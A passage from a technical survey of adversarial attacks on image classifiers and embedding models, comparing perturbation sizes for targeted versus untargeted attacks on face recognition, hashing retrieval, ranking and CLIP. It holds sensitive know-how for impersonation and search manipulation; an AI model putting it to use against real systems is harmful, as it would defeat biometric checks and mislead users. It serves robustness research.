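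The score also depends on the hardest image. If the last image required a perturbation of 10 instead of 3.0 for both the frontier and the attack, the optimality would rise to 98% even though the attack's errors on the other images were unchanged. Scores close to 100% can therefore hide noticeable differences in perturbation size, and an optimality of 98% does not mean that perturbations are 2% too large.

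Scionis and colleagues used this index to build combinations of attacks. They ran seven solvers, including the five above, on 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries. Most solvers had five random restarts, and all had nine runs directed at the most likely wrong classes. A greedy procedure then assigned queries to whichever run improved the average optimality most per query. They chose the combinations using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13.

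They compared these ensembles with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks that tests one fixed budget at a time. The table gives results on the 13 held-out networks with 12,000 queries per image. The last column compares robust accuracy at the budget that AutoAttack normally uses; lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Norm | AutoAttack, mean optimality | Ensemble, mean optimality | Ensemble matches or exceeds AutoAttack's optimality | Ensemble at least as strong at the usual budget |
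|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| $\ell_2$ | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The comparison of whole curves may favour the ensembles. AutoAttack doesn't return a minimum for each image, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve falls below the line between two points, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The comparison at the usual budget avoids this problem, although AutoAttack was designed for that setting. At that budget, the ensembles lowered average robust accuracy by 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack under $\ell_2$ and 0.6 points more under $\ell_1$, but by 0.2 points less under $\ell_\infty$.

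The ensembles achieve this with relatively few queries. The $\ell_1$ ensemble used 12,000, while Carlini and Wagner's 200,000 gradient steps amount to about 400,000, some 33 times as many. Of the 12,000 queries, 9,300 went to random restarts, so one run of even a modern solver often misses a smaller perturbation that another starting point would find. The ensembles also needed more than one solver. The $\ell_2$ ensemble combined ALMA, a primal-dual method and APGD-min, while the $\ell_\infty$ ensemble relied mainly on APGD-min and PDPGD. The procedure didn't select DDN for any ensemble.

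About 40% of the queries in the $\ell_2$ ensemble went to runs directed at a chosen class, but these runs only guide an untargeted search. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the nine directed runs cover every wrong label. If Scionis and colleagues had recorded separately which runs ended in the intended class, the same computation would also have given upper bounds for targeted attacks.

The optimality scores are also relative to the pool of solvers, all of which follow gradients with full access to the network. A score of 99.6% means that an ensemble comes close to the pool's best result. If a defence keeps every solver from finding small perturbations, the frontier lies far above the true minimum but the score remains high. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this problem for defences that obscure gradients or contain steps without a derivative. Only an exact minimum or a certificate could rule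 out such a gap.

All 30 networks are classifiers with a fixed score for each class, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about embedding models. The solvers should still work with the metric margin, but their ranking could change. An ImageNet classifier has 999 rivals to the target, each with one score, whereas a product gallery may have tens of thousands of references, several of them for the same label. The nearest rival may change much more often during a search of such a gallery, and random restarts might matter more.

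## Experiments that measure the perturbation needed

Producing a chosen label takes a larger perturbation than producing just any error, and the size of the difference depends on the network and the data. Researchers measure this difference by running the same solver on many images with different targets.

### Easy and hard targets for ordinary classifiers

Carlini and Wagner made this comparison in 2016 using 1,000 test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. Their attack produced the target label every time. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation.

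| Dataset | Labels | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The hardest target took a perturbation 1.9 times as large as the easiest on MNIST, 3.0 times on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 times on ImageNet. With 1,000 labels to choose from, the easiest is likely to be easier and the hardest harder. But the number of labels can't explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10, which both have ten. (The MNIST sizes are smaller than the 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 from Carlini and Wagner's comparison of penalties. Those may be squared norms, since the squares of the sizes in the table are 1.85, 3.10 and 6.76.)

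The factors also depend on the norm. Under $\ell_\infty$ they are only 1.8, 2.1 and 2.5. They are larger under $\ell_0$, where the attack on ImageNet changed 48 pixels for the easiest target, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest. Carlini and Wagner write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can give an ImageNet photograph any label. That changes a value by 1/255, or 0.004, which matches their $\ell_\infty$ result for the easiest target, but the hardest took 0.01, or two to three steps of 1/255.

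A weak attack can make targets look much harder to reach than they are. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step that changes every pixel value by the same amount. On ImageNet, it caused a wrong label on every image with an average change of 0.004, the same as Carlini and Wagner's attack. But it produced a randomly chosen label on only 2% of images and never produced the label that was hardest to reach.

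The perturbations are also much too small to make an image look like the target. Carlini and Wagner started from a completely black image, which the MNIST network labels as a 1, and perturbed it to get each of the other nine labels. No digit was recognisable in the resulting images, whereas an older attack had produced recognisable shapes for four of them. When they started from real digits, they could see the $\ell_2$ perturbation in only a few cases, such as changing the label of a 7 to 6.

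### A broader comparison from 2026

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found smaller differences between targets. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (15 classes) and food (30 classes), and AI-generated pictures classified by which of ten image generators made them. They resized the images in each collection to four sizes and trained 16 models per size. At each size, they attacked the model that best withstood untargeted attacks, targeting every class.

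They report distortion as the mean square change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeed. Its square root is proportional to the $\ell_2$ norm, so the table gives the square roots of the distortion ratios. Each entry is the size of the targeted perturbation divided by that of the untargeted one.

| Images | Target | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Average | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
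| Seeds | Hardest class | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Food | Average | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Food | Hardest class | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Generators | Average | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| Generators | Hardest class | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

An average target thus needed a perturbation 1.5 to 2 times as large as an untargeted attack. The factors for the hardest class are well below Carlini and Wagner's 6.9 for ImageNet, partly because there are at most 30 labels. Carlini and Wagner also pick the hardest target separately for each image, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues pick the one class that is hardest over all images.

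The factors may be too high. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the attack's step size for untargeted attacks but fixed it at 0.01 for targeted ones, so part of the difference may come from a less careful search in the targeted case.

They conclude that choosing the label requires only a modestly larger perturbation, and that the difference shrinks as images get larger. The food photographs are the best evidence for the effect of image size, because the same architecture was the most robust at all four sizes. In the other two collections, the architecture changes with image size.

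This claim also depends on the unit. For the food photographs, the mean square change falls as resolution rises, but the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation grows because there are more pixels to change. The norm rises from 1.97 to 5.21 for an untargeted attack and from 3.71 to 8.46 for an average target. The extra $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to choose the label therefore rises from about 1.7 to 3.2, even though the ratio of targeted to untargeted perturbation falls.

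Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also give a geometric argument for expecting a small extra cost. In a high-dimensional cube, nearly every point lies close to any region that fills a reasonable share of the volume. Their proof uses this to bound the extra distance needed to reach a region with a share $V$ of the volume, compared with one that fills half of it, at about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}} .$$

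For a share of one in 1,000, this is 1.48, regardless of image size. For one in 11,000, it is 1.72, so even a label with a tiny region would need only a slightly larger perturbation. But the argument depends on images being spread fairly evenly over all possible pixel values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show that real image classes occupy a minute part of that space, and that this part shrinks rapidly as resolution increases. With the values they measured, the theory gives no useful prediction.

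### Embedding models

One of these models comes close to a metric model. It is a classifier built on CLIP, an OpenAI network that gives images and matching captions nearby embeddings, but it uses a small trained network rather than a reference set to turn the embedding into a label. It was the most robust model on the generator pictures at 400 by 400 pixels and had the largest factors in the table, 1.97 and 2.55. This is weak evidence that embeddings make targets harder to reach, because it is a single case and the model also compressed its inputs as a defence. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues add that the ratios are less reliable when perturbations are this small.

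Without the compression, a root-mean-square change of about one eighteenth of a grey level (one level is 1/255 of the pixel range) was enough to cause an error on 90% of the pictures. A change this small can move at most 1.3% of the pixel values by half a level or more, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase most of the changes.

In face verification, the targeted attack can even take the smaller perturbation, because impersonation and dodging start from different pairs of photographs. Dong and colleagues attacked the face recognition network CosFace with full access to it. The mean square change was 0.000017 for dodging, which stops two photographs of one person from matching, and 0.000008 for impersonation. The $\ell_2$ norm was therefore about 30% smaller for impersonation. (A search that could see only whether the photographs matched reached 0.000016 for dodging after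 100,000 queries, so two very different methods roughly agree on that figure.)

The position of the threshold may explain this. Yang and colleagues set the threshold for a public CosFace model at a squared distance of 1.507. Two strangers' embeddings that are at right angles have a squared distance of 2, so impersonation has to reduce it by only 0.49. If two photographs of one person are at a squared distance of 0.8, dodging has to increase it by 0.71. This result for verification doesn't carry over to a system that names the closest person in a gallery, where the impersonator's embedding has to be closer to the target's than to anyone else's.

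### Checking a gradient attack against exact minima

For nearest-neighbour classifiers on raw pixels, quadratic programs give the exact minimum perturbation, so researchers can check how close a gradient-based search comes to it. Sitawarin and Wagner designed a gradient-based search in 2020 for classifiers in which the $k$ nearest references vote.

Their attack follows only a few references at a time, which they call guide samples. Half of these come from one wrong class, chosen because its closest examples have the smallest average distance to the input. The other half are the closest examples with the correct label. The attack then solves

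$$\min_\delta\ c\,\|\delta\|_2^2+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\Bigl(0,\ w_i\bigl(\|f(x+\delta)-f(a_i)\|^2-\eta^2\bigr)+\Delta\Bigr),$$

where $m$ is the number of guide samples and $\eta$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference, so references within $\eta$ get a vote. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for guides from the wrong class, which the attack pulls inside this distance, and $-1$ for guides with the correct label, which it pushes outside. The small gap $\Delta$ prevents ties. For a classifier on raw pixels, $f(x)=x$.

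The 2019 version of the attack fixed $\eta$ and the guides at the start, whereas the new version updates them about every 20 steps. Suppose the input is at $(1,0)$, its own label's reference is at $(0,0)$ and the target's is at $(2,4)$, with $k=1$. Then $\eta$ starts at 1. If it stays fixed, the penalty reaches zero only within a distance of 1 of the target's reference, after a perturbation of 3.12. If $\eta$ is updated, it grows as the input moves away from $(0,0)$, and the penalty reaches zero at the line halfway between the two references, after the minimum perturbation of 1.79.

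To keep the search from getting stuck, Sitawarin and Wagner run it from the original input and again from each of the nearest examples of other classes, adding a little noise each time. They choose $c$ by binary search, check the label periodically and keep the smallest perturbation that works.

To make the attack targeted, one sets the label of the wrong-class guides to $t$. Two further changes are necessary, although Sitawarin and Wagner write that everything else stays the same. The extra starting points should be examples labelled $t$, and a perturbation should count as a success only if the classifier returns $t$. Otherwise the attack may keep a smaller perturbation that produces a third label.

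They tested the attack on telling 3s from 5s in MNIST, with 1,000 stored images of each digit. Each image has only one possible wrong label, so the untargeted results are also targeted results. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbations.

| Neighbours that vote | Quadratic programs | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.475 (exact) | 3.434 | 2.748 |
| 3 | 2.986 (approximate) | 3.913 | 2.967 |
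| 5 | 3.247 (approximate) | 3.976 | 3.091 |

With one neighbour, the 2020 attack overestimated the minimum by 11% and the 2019 attack by 39%. The 2020 attack took five minutes for 100 images, compared with 30 hours for this exact method and about three minutes for Wang and colleagues' faster exact method. With three or five neighbours, computing an exact solution was infeasible. The approximate programs took 11 and 44 hours, and the 2020 attack found smaller perturbations than they did in five minutes.

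An error of 11% is fairly small, but this problem doesn't involve a neural network. The error could be larger for a deep metric model.

### Nearest neighbours on network features

Sitawarin and Wagner then attacked classifiers that give an image the most common label among its nearest neighbours, which are found using features computed by a network. They used 100 correctly classified MNIST images per classifier and counted any wrong label as a success.

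| Classifier | Average $\ell_2$ perturbation |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.40 |
| Neighbours on one layer | 1.52 |
| Neighbours on four layers (deep kNN) | 1.75 |
| Neighbours on a 64-number summary of three layers | 1.26 |
| Network trained on attacked images | 2.83 |

The one-layer version most resembles a metric model. It gives an image the most common label among the five nearest references in the embedding, although its network was trained as an ordinary classifier. Its average perturbation is 9% larger than the plain network's. This difference does not show that nearest neighbours make a network harder to attack, because it is smaller than the 11% by which the attack used on this version missed the exact minimum on raw pixels, and because Sitawarin and Wagner used a different attack, Carlini–Wagner, on the plain network.

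The benefit of nearest neighbours had looked much larger under an earlier, weaker attack. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) reported an average perturbation of 2.11 with nearest neighbours in place of the network's last layer and 1.47 without, and concluded that this replacement consistently makes a network more robust. In the 2020 tests on the one-layer classifier, the old attack needed a perturbation of 2.10 and the new one 1.52, so most of the apparent benefit came from the old attack's weakness.

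Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 experiments also included a network trained partly with a loss that, like metric learning, draws images of the same class together in the embedding. When its features were classified by a vote among neighbours, this network was the most accurate (99.4%) of the seven they compared before adding any adversarial training, but it took the smallest average perturbation to fool (1.71). They suggest that training for tight clusters may make a network particularly sensitive. If so, metric models could be easier to attack than ordinary classifiers, but the evidence comes from one network, tested with the weaker attack.

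Sitawarin and Wagner calculated a guarantee under the nearest-reference rule for another network, whose sensitivity they could bound. For 80% of the test images, no perturbation of size 0.5 or less could change the label, and for 36%, none of size 1 or less could. The guaranteed minimum perturbation averaged 0.86. These guarantees and the 1.52 don't bracket a single minimum, because they come from different networks.

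The minimum perturbation for deep kNN may be well below even the $\ell_2$ norm of 1.75 that Sitawarin and Wagner reported in 2020, using an attack that minimises that norm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, trained a small network to imitate the neighbours' votes and used its gradients for the attack. They reduced the accuracy of deep kNN on MNIST to 5.7% with an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 1.49, although their attack limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm and doesn't minimise $\ell_2$. The two teams trained their own networks and used different test images, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

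Changing the label Deep kNN assigns takes a much smaller perturbation than making nearly all the neighbours come from the target class. Deep kNN uses 75 neighbours from each of four layers, 300 in total. The average perturbation rose from 1.75 to 3.39 when Sitawarin and Wagner required about 98% of the neighbours to come from the target class, and to 4.03 when they required all of them. At these sizes the changes were clearly visible and contained features of the target digit. The attack chose the target class itself, so a digit picked in advance might need a larger perturbation. But Sitawarin and Wagner warn that a better attack might need a smaller one.

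### Labels from the nearest code word

Tondi and colleagues tested attacks with targets chosen in advance on networks that return the label with the closest code word. This closely resembles the centroid rule, with a fixed vector of 1s and −1s in place of each average embedding. However, the code words are all at right angles, so the classes are equally far apart. In a gallery of faces, some people's average embeddings would be much closer together than others'.

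Each test used 200 correctly classified images, each with a random wrong label as its target. An attack had to produce exactly that label within an hour. The table gives results for 32 classes of German traffic signs, including two step sizes for JMA, the paper's own linearised attack.

| Attack | Success rate | Average distortion ($\times10^{-4}$) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMA, smaller steps | 93% | 1.2 | 18 |
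| JMA, larger steps | 98% | 1.5 | 9 |
| Specialised code-word attack | 93% | 1.9 | 2,313 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 31% | 1.1 | 1,454 |

Tondi and colleagues call their distortion measure a mean square error, but the formula they print is for its square root, $\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. The name appears to be right and the formula wrong. On MNIST, they report a distortion of 0.0039 for a JMA run with 95% success. Carlini and Wagner's average $\ell_2$ norm of 1.76 for random targets corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.063 per pixel, which is close to the square root of 0.0039. If 0.0039 were the root-mean-square change, JMA's perturbations would be about a sixteenth as large as Carlini and Wagner's. The comparisons below therefore take the square root of the reported distortions when converting them to $\ell_2$ norms.

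Where both attacks succeed on 93% of images, JMA's perturbations are about 20% smaller than the specialised attack's, and JMA finds them more than a hundred times faster. The specialised attack solves a harder problem than necessary because it is designed to match every sign in the target's code word, while the network assigns the target label whenever that code word is the closest to its output.

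The Carlini–Wagner attack was also at a disadvantage because Tondi and colleagues applied it after the function that squeezes each output into the range from −1 to 1, where gradients can become very small. JMA works on the values before that step. An ordinary embedding has no such function, so the attack's 31% success rate is a poor guide to how it would do on a metric model. The attack may also have needed more steps, since its success rate was still rising, from 8% in the shortest runs to 31% in the longest.

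On CIFAR-10, with ten code words, the longest Carlini–Wagner runs succeeded on 99% of images and took 340 seconds per image. JMA succeeded on all the images, took 3 seconds per image, and produced perturbations about 17% smaller on average. This is the fairest of these comparisons because both methods' average perturbation sizes cover nearly all the images.

On the traffic signs, by contrast, the Carlini–Wagner attack has the smallest average distortion in the table only because the average leaves out its failures. The 31% of images on which it succeeded were probably easy ones. Carlini and Wagner's own tests on MNIST show the same effect. With a penalty based on the gap between probabilities, the average size of the successful perturbations fell from 4.55 for the easiest target to 3.22 for a random one and 2.93 for the hardest. Harder targets appeared to need smaller perturbations because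 the success rate fell from 80% to 44% and then to 18%.

Reporting a median or another percentile avoids this problem if failed attempts are treated as needing a larger perturbation than any successful one. Yang and colleagues use the median for face models, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the 90% level. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on the traffic signs, even the median would be undefined, because most attempts failed.

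Tondi and colleagues also attacked an ordinary traffic-sign classifier with one output per class. The Carlini–Wagner attack did better there, succeeding on 82% of images with an average distortion of 0.79 (in the units of the table). JMA with small steps succeeded on 81% with a distortion of 1.6, so its perturbations were about 40% larger. With larger steps it succeeded on 98%, with a distortion of 4.3. The speeds again differed greatly. JMA with small steps took 7 seconds per image, and Carlini–Wagner took 1,885.

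Tondi and colleagues attribute JMA's larger perturbations to its changing all the outputs, while the Carlini–Wagner attack mainly raises the target's output. But the minimum perturbation for the linearised network should be just as good for this kind of output. Another likely cause is that JMA stops soon after it reaches the target region and shortens only its last step, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack keeps reducing the whole perturbation.

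Most of these tests use small datasets, with at most 32 code words. Tondi and colleagues' largest test used an ordinary classifier with 2,000 ImageNet classes, closer to the number of people in a real gallery. JMA reached 99% of its random targets with a root-mean-square change of about half a grey level, but each iteration took about 17 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds on the traffic signs. Tondi and colleagues attribute the extra time to the larger optimisation problem. They ran no other attack on this task, so the result doesn't show how close JMA came to the minimum perturbation.

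## Experiments that steer an input towards a target embedding

Many attacks on metric models ignore the decision rule. The attacker picks one embedding $u$ to represent the target, such as the embedding of a photograph of Ben, and perturbs the input to bring its embedding closer to $u$, keeping the perturbation within a fixed limit. The impersonation attacks of Yang and colleagues work this way. This shortcut is popular because it is simple, requiring only one picture of Ben and no information about anyone else in the gallery.

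Matching a target embedding is a stricter goal than getting a chosen label. In the two-dimensional example, moving the input onto C's nearer reference takes a perturbation of 4.12, while the smallest perturbation that produces the label C is 1.79. The size of a matching perturbation is therefore a loose upper bound on the minimum needed for the label, unless the attacker stops as soon as the label changes.

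An attack can often produce Ben's label without matching his reference embedding exactly. Let $r$ be the distance from Ben's reference embedding to the nearest one with another label. By the triangle inequality, any embedding less than $r/2$ from Ben's gets his label under the nearest-reference rule. For example, if embeddings have length 1 and the nearest reference with another label is at right angles to Ben's, $r$ is about 1.41, so any embedding within 0.7 of Ben's gets his label.

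### Matching another image

The method comes from work on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a source image until an internal layer of the network responded almost as it did to an unrelated guide image. Each colour value could change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They tested this on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs with CaffeNet, an early image classifier, matching the 4,096 numbers in the last layer before the class scores. The network gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label and none the source's, although the attack never used the labels.

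When the perturbation was limited to 5 levels, an average of 32% of the original distance to the guide remained. This fell to 12% with a limit of 10 levels and 5% with 25. Many labels may have changed well below the limit of 10, but Sabour and colleagues used the same limit for every image instead of looking for the smallest one that worked.

When they replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image, optimising left at least 80% of the distance, which illustrates why JMA has to be iterative. Training mattered little, since 12% of the distance remained at 10 levels on both the trained network and one with random orthonormal weights. The method worked less well on low-resolution images and handwritten characters, where the budget sometimes had to be so large that traces of the guide became visible.

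### Face recognition

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, applied the idea to faces. LOTS stands for layerwise origin–target synthesis. It repeats the step

$$x\leftarrow\text{clip}\Bigl(x-\frac{g}{\max|g|}\Bigr),\qquad g=\nabla_x\,\tfrac12\|f(x)-u\|^2 ,$$

where pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\max|g|$ is the largest entry of the gradient. Each step changes the most influential value by one level and the others by proportionally less. As *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining face recognition, points out, the fast gradient sign method instead uses only the sign of the gradient.

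Whether LOTS or the sign method is better depends on the norm. Suppose an image has two values, with gradients of 1 and 0.1. LOTS changes them by 1 and 0.1 levels, while the sign method changes both by 1. The LOTS step reduces the loss about 30% more than a sign step of the same $\ell_2$ size, at least for small steps, but the sign step reduces it about 9% more when the two have the same $\ell_\infty$ size.

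Rozsa and colleagues built a gallery of 2,622 people by averaging the embeddings of up to 50 photographs of each. They took one photograph of each of 12 attackers, six of whom were in the gallery, and tried to alter it so that its embedding matched every other person's average in turn. Each attempt stopped once the system accepted the photograph as the target, or after 500 steps. All of the roughly 31,000 attempts succeeded, whether the system used Euclidean or cosine distance. Against the classifier that the embeddings came from, about 98% succeeded.

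The changes were also harder to see in attacks on the cosine system. On a similarity score where 1 means two images look the same, the altered photographs of the six outsiders averaged 0.992 for these attacks and 0.983 for attacks on the classifier's output. Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems that compare embeddings are easier to attack than the classifier.

But the attack on the classifier had to meet a stricter condition. The classifier returns the target only if the target scores higher than 2,621 other people. The embedding systems only had to match the photograph to the target, at a threshold that accepts one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. At that rate, an unaltered photograph already matches two or three people in the gallery by chance. The looser condition may explain part of the difference. The embeddings also came from a network trained as a classifier, without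 the further triplet-loss step that some face systems add.

Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, ran a larger test on more accurate models, using the gradient's sign. Their update is

$$x\leftarrow\text{clip}\bigl(x-\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\|f(x)-f(a)\|^2\bigr),$$

where $a$ is a photograph of the target and the clipping keeps every value within $\varepsilon$ levels of the original. (They print a plus sign in place of the minus, which would move the embedding away from the target.) They used all 13,233 photographs in the LFW face set to impersonate five people, which makes 66,165 attacks per model. The attack had to bring the distance below a threshold that again accepts one in 1,000 pairs of strangers.

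The attack succeeded 100.0% of the time with a budget of 5 levels and about six steps, on each of three models trained on different face collections. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation is therefore at most 5 levels for practically every pair, though a 100% success rate doesn't show how far below 5 it is. A single step of 10 levels succeeded in 98.3% to 99.8% of cases.

Zhong and Deng also attacked the same networks as classifiers, trying to make each network assign the input the same training identity as the target. With 10 levels, the attack succeeded every time on the model with 9,131 training identities, but only 69.2% of the time on the one with 85,164. Having more identities may make a given label harder to reach, though the models were also trained on different photographs.

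### Hash codes and the majority vote

Large image search systems often store each picture as a short string of bits, because bits are quick to compare. A network outputs one number per bit, and the system keeps only its sign. The distance between two pictures is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ.

In *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) wanted a query picture to return images of a chosen class. They collected the codes of several images of that class and looked for the code with the smallest average distance to them. Each bit adds to the total distance independently, so the best value for each bit is the one most of the codes have. For the codes 1011, 1110 and 1000, this gives 1010.

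This code differs from each of the three by one bit, so its total distance is 3, while each of the three has a total distance of 4 to the other two. The chosen code belongs to none of the images, and possibly to no real image.

The attack then pushes the query's code towards the voted one. The sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Bai and colleagues replace the function with $\tanh(\alpha f(x))$, a smooth curve from $-1$ to 1. For images, they start with $\alpha=0.1$, where the curve is shallow and has useful gradients, and raise it to 1 during the second half of the 2,000 steps.

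They attacked 100 queries per dataset, each with a random target label, and used nine images of the target class for the vote. Every pixel value could change by up to 0.032, or about 8 levels. The table gives mean average precision in per cent for 64-bit codes. This measure is high when images with the right label fill the top of the result list. ImageNet and NUS-WIDE contain photographs, and JHMDB contains videos.

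| Query | Label counted as right | ImageNet | NUS-WIDE | JHMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Target | 2.0 | 38.7 | 6.9 |
| Random noise | Target | 2.1 | 38.6 | 6.9 |
| Aimed at one image's code | Target | 65.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| Aimed at the majority code | Target | 82.1 | 88.8 | 66.1 |
| Unchanged | Its own | 70.1 | 81.6 | 45.5 |

Using nine images instead of one raised the score by 16 points on ImageNet and 22 on JHMDB. A single image may be an outlier or close to another class, and the vote reduces that risk. With only three images, altered queries on ImageNet and JHMDB already found the target class more reliably than ordinary queries found their own (last row of the table), probably because the voted code is more typical of its class than the codes of most real images.

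The attack also worked, though less well, on ten ImageNet classes that were not in the hashing network's training data, with a score of 52.2%. This matters for metric models because their users often add new labels after training.

The perturbations had an average root-mean-square size of 0.0084 on ImageNet, or about two levels. This isn't an estimate of the minimum, because the attack doesn't try to shrink a perturbation that is already within the budget.

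### Places in a result list

A shop that wants more customers may only need its product to appear higher in the search results. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, define attacks with this kind of goal, in which no label has to change. To raise a product picture $c$ in the results for a query $q$, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{x\in X}\max\bigl(0,\ \|f(q)-f(c+\delta)\|-\|f(q)-f(x)\|\bigr),$$

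where $X$ is the set of all pictures in the database. Each picture that ranks ahead of $c$ adds to the sum, which reaches zero once $c$ is first. The objective therefore measures progress towards the actual goal, unlike the distance to a fixed point. Here, though, the attacker alters one of the stored pictures, whereas an attack on a face recognition system usually alters the query.

One of their tests used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and a network trained with the triplet loss. The table gives the altered picture's average rank as a percentage of the list, so 0 is the top. To raise a picture, they chose queries at random, so it started near 50, but to lower one, they chose queries for which it started in the top 1%.

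| Budget | Raise, one query | Raise, ten queries | Lower, one query | Lower, ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 31.7 | 38.9 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| 77/255 | 1.0 | 22.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |

Even with the large budget, 30% of the pixel range, a picture rose only to around the top 1% on average, or about 100th in a list of 10,000, so ranking first would take a larger perturbation. Raising a picture for ten random queries at once is harder because its embedding can't be close to ten scattered points. In the lowering test, the ten queries were all similar to the picture, so moving its embedding away from one also moved it away from the rest.

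An attacker who alters the query can promote a product in the same way, but this may fill the results with unrelated items. When Zhou and colleagues added a term that kept the original top results in place, an attack with the large budget moved a random product only from about 50 to 40.

Person re-identification is a related task, in which a system searches photographs from several cameras for the pedestrian shown in a query photograph. In *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch compared two attacks on these systems. One attack pushes the query's embedding away from those of other photographs of the same person, and the other pulls it towards those of someone else. They tested both on Market-1501, with 3,368 queries and 19,732 gallery photographs.

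Pushing was more effective at small budgets. Pulling overtook it only from about 5 levels, even though the target was the most distant identity, chosen to disrupt the ranking as much as possible. Doing both at 5 levels reduced mean average precision from 76.0% to 0.5% on a network trained as a classifier, and from 67.7% to 0.1% on one trained with the triplet loss (both with Euclidean distance). An attacker with no other photographs could push the embedding away from its starting point, which reduced mean average precision to 2.3% and 0.2% respectively.

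These figures measure how completely the right person disappears from the top of the list, regardless of who replaces that person, so they provide little information about targeted attacks. Bouniot and colleagues chose the identity to pull the input towards, but they did not count how often that identity came first.

### Image–text models used as classifiers

CLIP and similar models can classify images without further training. The user embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each class, and an image gets the label of the class whose sentence embedding is closest to its own. This is the nearest-reference rule with one reference per label, except that the references are texts.

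The most recent test, *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026), had full access to the CLIP model it attacked and used 1,000 ImageNet class descriptions as the possible labels. It attacked 550 photographs from three collections, with a random target for each and a budget of 32 levels. Every photograph got its target label by the time the cosine between its embedding and that of the target description had reached 0.50, an angle of 60 degrees. Getting the label therefore took far less than matching the target embedding, which would need a cosine of 1.

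Their main interest was in other programs that use the same embedding, such as ones that write captions. For these, coming closer to the target description didn't always help. CLIP puts images and texts in separate parts of the embedding space, and an image that moves too far towards the texts may no longer look like an image to a caption writer trained on image embeddings. Sawai and Zhou therefore maximise

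$$f(x+\delta)\cdot c_t+\lambda\,\bigl(c_t-f(x+\delta)\bigr)\cdot\hat g ,$$

where $c_t$ is the embedded target description, all embeddings have length 1, and $\hat g$ is the direction from the average image embedding to the average text embedding. The second term keeps the altered image on the image side. On the 350 photographs from ImageNet-V2, it raised the share of captions that reflected the target from 44.0% to 57.4% for one caption writer. It made no difference to the labels, which were already right 100% of the time.

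Earlier attacks on such models aimed for the closest possible match to a target embedding, though an attacker who only wants the label could stop much sooner. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) reports altered inputs that ended up far closer to their target than a natural counterpart, such as a real photograph of the thing described. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) changed images unnoticeably to match the embeddings of chosen texts, and report success in 100% of cases.

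All these attacks optimise against a model the attacker can inspect. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested whether their attack transferred to nine CLIP models it had never used. They also attempted the harder task of finding a single perturbation of up to 12 levels that works on every image. A perturbation that gives every image the same label must be at least as large as the largest minimum for any single image.

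The targeted attack maximises the average cosine similarity between the altered images and a chosen text, over many images and several models. Each step uses only some of the available models, favouring those that the perturbation fools least. The untargeted version moves images away from their original embeddings. Across eight image collections, accuracy on the unseen models fell by an average of 48.4% of its original value when the untargeted attack used one model, 69.2% with 16 and 75.6% with 64.

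These percentages count any wrong label. Producing a chosen label on an unseen model is harder, because its boundaries are in different places and the input has to land in one particular region. In Sabour and colleagues' experiments with classifiers, an average of 54% of the images made for one network fooled the others, but those networks usually didn't return the guide's label. Targeted transfer can happen, though. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a targeted perturbation steers a large vision–language model towards the chosen text.

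### What to aim at

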